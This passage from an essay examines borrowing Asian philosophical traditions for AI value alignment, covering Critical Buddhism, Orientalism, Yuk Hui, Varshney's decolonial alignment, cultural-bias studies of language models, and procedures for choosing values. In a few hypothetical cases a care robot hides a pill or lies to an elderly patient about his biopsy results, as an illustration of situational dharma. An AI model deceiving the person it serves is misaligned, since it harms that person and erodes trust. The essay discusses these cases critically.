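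Critics of borrowing often warn against taking one concept without the restraints around it. Han Fei did roughly that, but the Zen masters had the precepts, the monasteries and decades of practice. Two Japanese scholars, Hakamaya Noriaki and Matsumoto Shirō, think the masters still lacked a reason to correct injustice. Their movement, Critical Buddhism, attacks the doctrine that all beings are already enlightened, because it makes right and wrong fundamentally the same. Hakamaya also rejects treating a teacher as infallible. If he is right, the most useful restraint is a person with the standing to contradict the master, and an engineer would not get one by importing every text in the canon.

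### What "non-Western" covers

Han Fei, Laozi, Nāgārjuna and Yasutani are all "non-Western", but they agree on very little. The literary scholar Edward Said argued in *Orientalism* (1978) that European writers had portrayed "the Orient" as the West's opposite, irrational and unchanging, in ways that helped justify ruling it. Admirers can keep the same opposition but make it flattering, describing the East as wise, holistic and free of ego.

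Asian writers have sometimes helped create this picture. Victoria quotes the Zen scholar David Loy, who traces the image of Zen as the soul of Japan to the period after Western powers forced the country open. Japanese intellectuals needed an identity to set against the West, and some Westerners wanted a superior "other" to use in criticising their own society. A designer who treats that image as ancient wisdom is relying partly on nineteenth-century ideas.

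Milder generalisations also cause problems. LSE's *The Polymathics of AI Ethics* contrasts a Western emphasis on "knowing that" with a Chinese emphasis on "knowing how". But Aristotle's practical wisdom is know-how, and Han Fei wanted officials to follow written law. These exceptions don't refute the contrast, which the paper makes only in general terms, but they matter to an engineer, who works from particular texts and can't infer a text's emphasis from the general tendency of its civilisation.

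Worries about technology don't divide neatly between East and West either. An excerpt from *Machine Decision Is Not Final* published by Big Think (2025) places the gardener who refuses the well-sweep alongside Western Europeans who resisted Hindu-Arabic numerals and a German critic of early photography who called the wish to capture images blasphemous, on the grounds that no machine could capture the image of God. The excerpt also gives Chinese examples of enthusiasm for technology. The Mohists, rivals of the Confucians, sided with artisans, and Buddhists were among the first to use printing.

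Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, nevertheless sees a real difference in attitudes to AI. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* gives three reasons why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed than Western ones about threats to human existence. First, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place human beings above the rest of nature, and Daoist stories already include many immortals, so a digital super-being would not be such a foreign idea. Second, the *Book of Changes*, an ancient classic behind both Confucian and Daoist thought, treats change as the normal state of things. Third, all three traditions teach people to examine themselves first, which suggests that the people who make AI are more of a danger than AI itself.

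The same philosophers do worry about lost autonomy and purpose. Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten children's duties to their parents. They would probably object to the old man's robot even if it never hid a pill, because it does what his daughter should do.

Song also mentions that many of these philosophers don't believe that machines will become more intelligent than people. That alone could explain their calm, whether or not the *Book of Changes* influenced them. A survey could separate the two explanations by asking philosophers in both countries how likely superhuman machines are, and then comparing the fears of those who gave the same answer. Song's essay reports no survey, and it predates ChatGPT. In *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, the editors add that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese thought can serve business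 and geopolitical interests. Such claims could still be true, but those interests give readers a reason to check who is making them.

The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui thinks the differences go deeper than attitudes. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he argues that every technology belongs to a culture's picture of the cosmos. He coined the word "cosmotechnics" for the way technical activity joins the order of the world to the moral order. On this view, Cook Ding's knife makes sense only together with the Dao he follows in using it. Nineteenth-century Chinese reformers hoped to adopt Western machines and keep Chinese thought as their foundation. Hui thinks the plan failed because adopting the machines also meant adopting the understanding of the world built into them.

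If Hui is right, nobody can add wu-wei to an ordinary language model as an extra part. An obvious objection is that the same chips run in Shenzhen and California, and an old man in either place may need reminding to take his pills. Hui can answer that this sameness results from a particular history, and he accepts that technology has a universal side, since people everywhere extend their bodies and memories with tools. He doesn't recommend a return to tradition. He discusses the Kyoto School, Japanese philosophers who drew on Buddhist ideas of nothingness and hoped to overcome Western modernity, and whose project became entangled with Japan's empire. His argument contains no design, but it gives designers a reason to distrust quick borrowing.

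### Terms for borrowing

Varshney (2023), an engineer at IBM Research who grew up as a Hindu in the United States, makes the most detailed case for borrowing from Asian traditions. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, he argues that when companies train their own ethics into a language model and treat those ethics as valid for everyone, they repeat what colonial governments did in displacing the values of the people they ruled. He proposes Hindu moral thought as a starting point because its followers have always argued about what is right and have accepted scriptures that contradict one another.

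He relies on a distinction between two kinds of *dharma*, or right conduct. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* is common to everyone and includes telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* applies to a particular person in a particular situation. A soldier may believe in non-harm and still kill on the battlefield, and a doctor may believe in truth and still lie to save a patient from shock. Building this idea into a machine would change what it does as well as how it talks. A robot that followed the doctor's example might tell the old man that his biopsy results hadn't arrived.

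Varshney sets four requirements. Developers must be able to adjust a model to the communities it serves. Its values should come from those communities, and nobody should assume they are universal. People should be able to supply values as stories or images as well as commands. The tools must also be cheap enough to use. He illustrates the last point with Ekalavya, a tribal boy in the *Mahābhārata* who teaches himself archery in front of a statue of a royal instructor. The instructor demands his thumb as a fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use what he has learned. As a positive example, Varshney cites Jacaranda Health, which trained Meta's open model Llama 2 on 322 million tokens of Swahili so that it could answer health questions in East Africa.

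The chief difficulty with duties based on a person's station is their historical link to oppression. Critics argue that fond accounts of a tolerant Hinduism overlook the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the caste hierarchy, and law books that subordinate women. Varshney reports these objections, concedes that his own account could look idyllic, and cites a writer who thinks Hindus can separate their tradition from caste. He also reports that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims, which he calls a perversion of both decolonial theory and Hinduism.

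Varshney's four requirements don't rule out this perversion. A nationalist organisation could take an open model, adjust it to the values of what it calls its community, and satisfy all four. Varshney could appeal to sādhāraṇa-dharma, which forbids harm to anyone, but then at least one value would be universal after all. He dismisses the worry about models with too few controls as paternalistic and cites an argument that open models add negligible risk. That argument was about the models of 2023, and it gets weaker as models become more capable.

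Borrowing from a tradition can also exploit it. Varshney describes how AI companies take data and badly paid labour from poor communities and return little, and they could treat ideas the same way. A company might train a model on monks' commentaries, sell it as compassionate, and give the monasteries neither money nor a say. Secular mindfulness is the obvious precedent. This objection is weaker when a community wants to spread its teachings, as Buddhists have for most of their history. The Cambodian editors who offered the four corners of Indian logic to engineers plainly wanted engineers to use it. But permission to use a teaching doesn't include permission to speak for it, and it is hard to say who could give either kind of permission. A company looking for an authority on Zen in 1943 might well have chosen Yasutani, who supported Japan's war.

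Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses*, identifies two ways that respect for local values can become an excuse. One is to claim that a culture lacks some value, such as privacy, so ignoring it wrongs nobody there. The other is to claim that the culture holds a conflicting value, for example that state intervention is good. The makers of the household robot could use either excuse to keep recordings from the old man's bedroom, instead of asking him for permission.

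East Asian governments and their critics had a similar argument about human rights in the 1990s. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), governments accused of arbitrary killing or slavery seldom appealed to culture in their defence. The disagreements were about other rights, and often concerned which shared values should take priority. As a rough test, a designer can take an appeal to culture seriously when it is about priorities, but should be suspicious when it would excuse something that hardly anyone defends in public.

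Human rights are therefore the usual candidate for a common standard. Wong thinks a human rights approach still needs cultural values, both to be philosophically complete and to work in practice. Varshney is more hostile, and counts the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic included in the written principles for its Claude models, as another case of treating one morality as universal. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, makes the more modest point that the Declaration can't replace ethics. The robot couldn't use it to decide whether the old man's right to know outweighs his wish not to.

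Building a metaphysics into a system raises a further problem, because the people who use the system belong to many faiths. Varshney quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who warns that a single moral doctrine would impose values on people "who did not agree with them". Emptiness is such a doctrine, since it is incompatible with the immortal soul that most Christians and Muslims believe in. It also conflicts with the *ātman* in Varshney's own account of Hinduism, an essence of each individual that persists from one life to the next. A charter that included both as "Eastern wisdom" would contradict itself.

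Laukkonen and colleagues could reply that their machine needs emptiness only as a working habit, such as holding its beliefs loosely. A devout Catholic might accept that habit in a machine that gives medical advice. But she could fairly complain if the machine also weakened her belief in her soul when she came to it for comfort.

### The slant that is already there

An AI system can favour some cultures' values even if the company that made it didn't deliberately build in a tradition. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues gave five OpenAI models questions from an international values survey and compared the answers with those of nationally representative samples. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers prompted the newer models to answer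 as a person from a given country, the answers moved closer to that country's for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories. OpenAI has since replaced all five models.

The slant also depends on the language of the question. *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (2025), by Jackson Lu and two colleagues, compared how OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE responded to the same psychological measures in Chinese and in English. In Chinese, both models leaned further towards seeing a person as part of a group and explaining events by their whole context. GPT was also more likely to recommend advertisements with a group-minded message when asked in Chinese. So an old man and his daughter might get different advice from the same robot if one asked in Chinese and the other in English.

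In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), however, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested the assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values and found that the results changed with the format of the questions. A model's resemblance to a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its resemblance on others, and prompts to adopt a culture's point of view had erratic effects. A model's classification as Protestant European may therefore depend as much on the questionnaire as on the model.

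The 2026 worldview study points to a different kind of slant, since models from different companies agreed on many of the philosophical positions it covered. Nearly everyone may share some of these positions, but the agreement suggests that switching to another company's model may not add much variety.

Together these results show that values can't be left out, because a model gives value-laden answers whether or not anyone chose the values, but they aren't evidence for any particular replacement. If a model leans towards individual independence, adding non-duality might correct the lean, overcorrect it or change something unrelated, and its designers would have to test the model in several languages and formats to find out. One advantage of a deliberate slant is that its makers can publish it and let people object.

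### Experts, publics and users

Companies mostly choose a machine's values by expert selection, in which a small group writes the principles. Scholars and practitioners can catch mistakes that others would miss, such as treating wu-wei as mere inactivity, but they can also fail together. In Meiji Japan, the largest branch of Rinzai Zen asked one master, Nantembō, to judge which of its other masters were authentic. He called the compassionate taking of life a supreme bodhisattva practice, and his model student was a general. An expert panel for a machine should therefore include people from outside the tradition and from groups it has treated badly, such as Dalits in the case of dharma.

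Public deliberation gives the choice to a sample of the people the system will affect. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried something close to this in 2023 with *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The resulting list shared roughly half its ideas with the principles Anthropic had written itself, so the choice of procedure affected the result. But the participants mostly voted on one another's statements without discussing them, so the exercise was more like an opinion poll. They also all lived in one country, where a majority could outvote all the Buddhists.

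Letting each user choose avoids outvoting anyone. Suppose 100 patients will each ask a robot about a biopsy. Sixty want the plain truth, 25 want a relative to hear first, and 15 would rather not know. A majority vote gives everybody the truth, which suits 60 of them. If each patient sets the rule for their own robot, all 100 can have what they want. But many people never change a setting. If truth is the default and one in ten of the patients who want something else changes it, the robot suits 64 patients (60 + 4). If silence is the default and the same proportion changes it, the robot suits about 24 (15 + 8.5). Whoever picks the default therefore decides how most patients are treated, unless the robot asks each patient at the start.

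| Procedure | Main strength | Main weakness | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert selection | Knows the texts and their history | Experts can share a blind spot | Whoever appoints the experts |
| Public deliberation | Includes people whom the system affects | Can outvote minorities | Whoever draws the sample and frames the questions |
| User choice within limits | Lets people of different faiths differ | Can't settle conflicts between users | Whoever sets the limits and the defaults |

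Some decisions can't be left to one user. The old man may choose how bluntly his robot speaks to him, but not whether it lies to his daughter, and two patients who need the same dose of medicine can't each have their own rule for allocating it. A user also shouldn't be able to choose Han Fei's version of wu-wei and use it to watch his nurses. These cases need limits that apply to everyone, and a public body has a better claim to set them than a company or a council of monks. Experts could advise it on what a tradition contains and how people have abused it.

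Such a body could write its limits as rules of conduct, which people can accept for different reasons without sharing a metaphysics. A Buddhist may oppose lying to the daughter because of a precept, a Catholic because of a commandment, and the daughter because she wants to know how her father is. They would still need a way to complain and have the rule changed, because a teacher can reinterpret a rule, as Yasutani did for his readers with the rule against killing.
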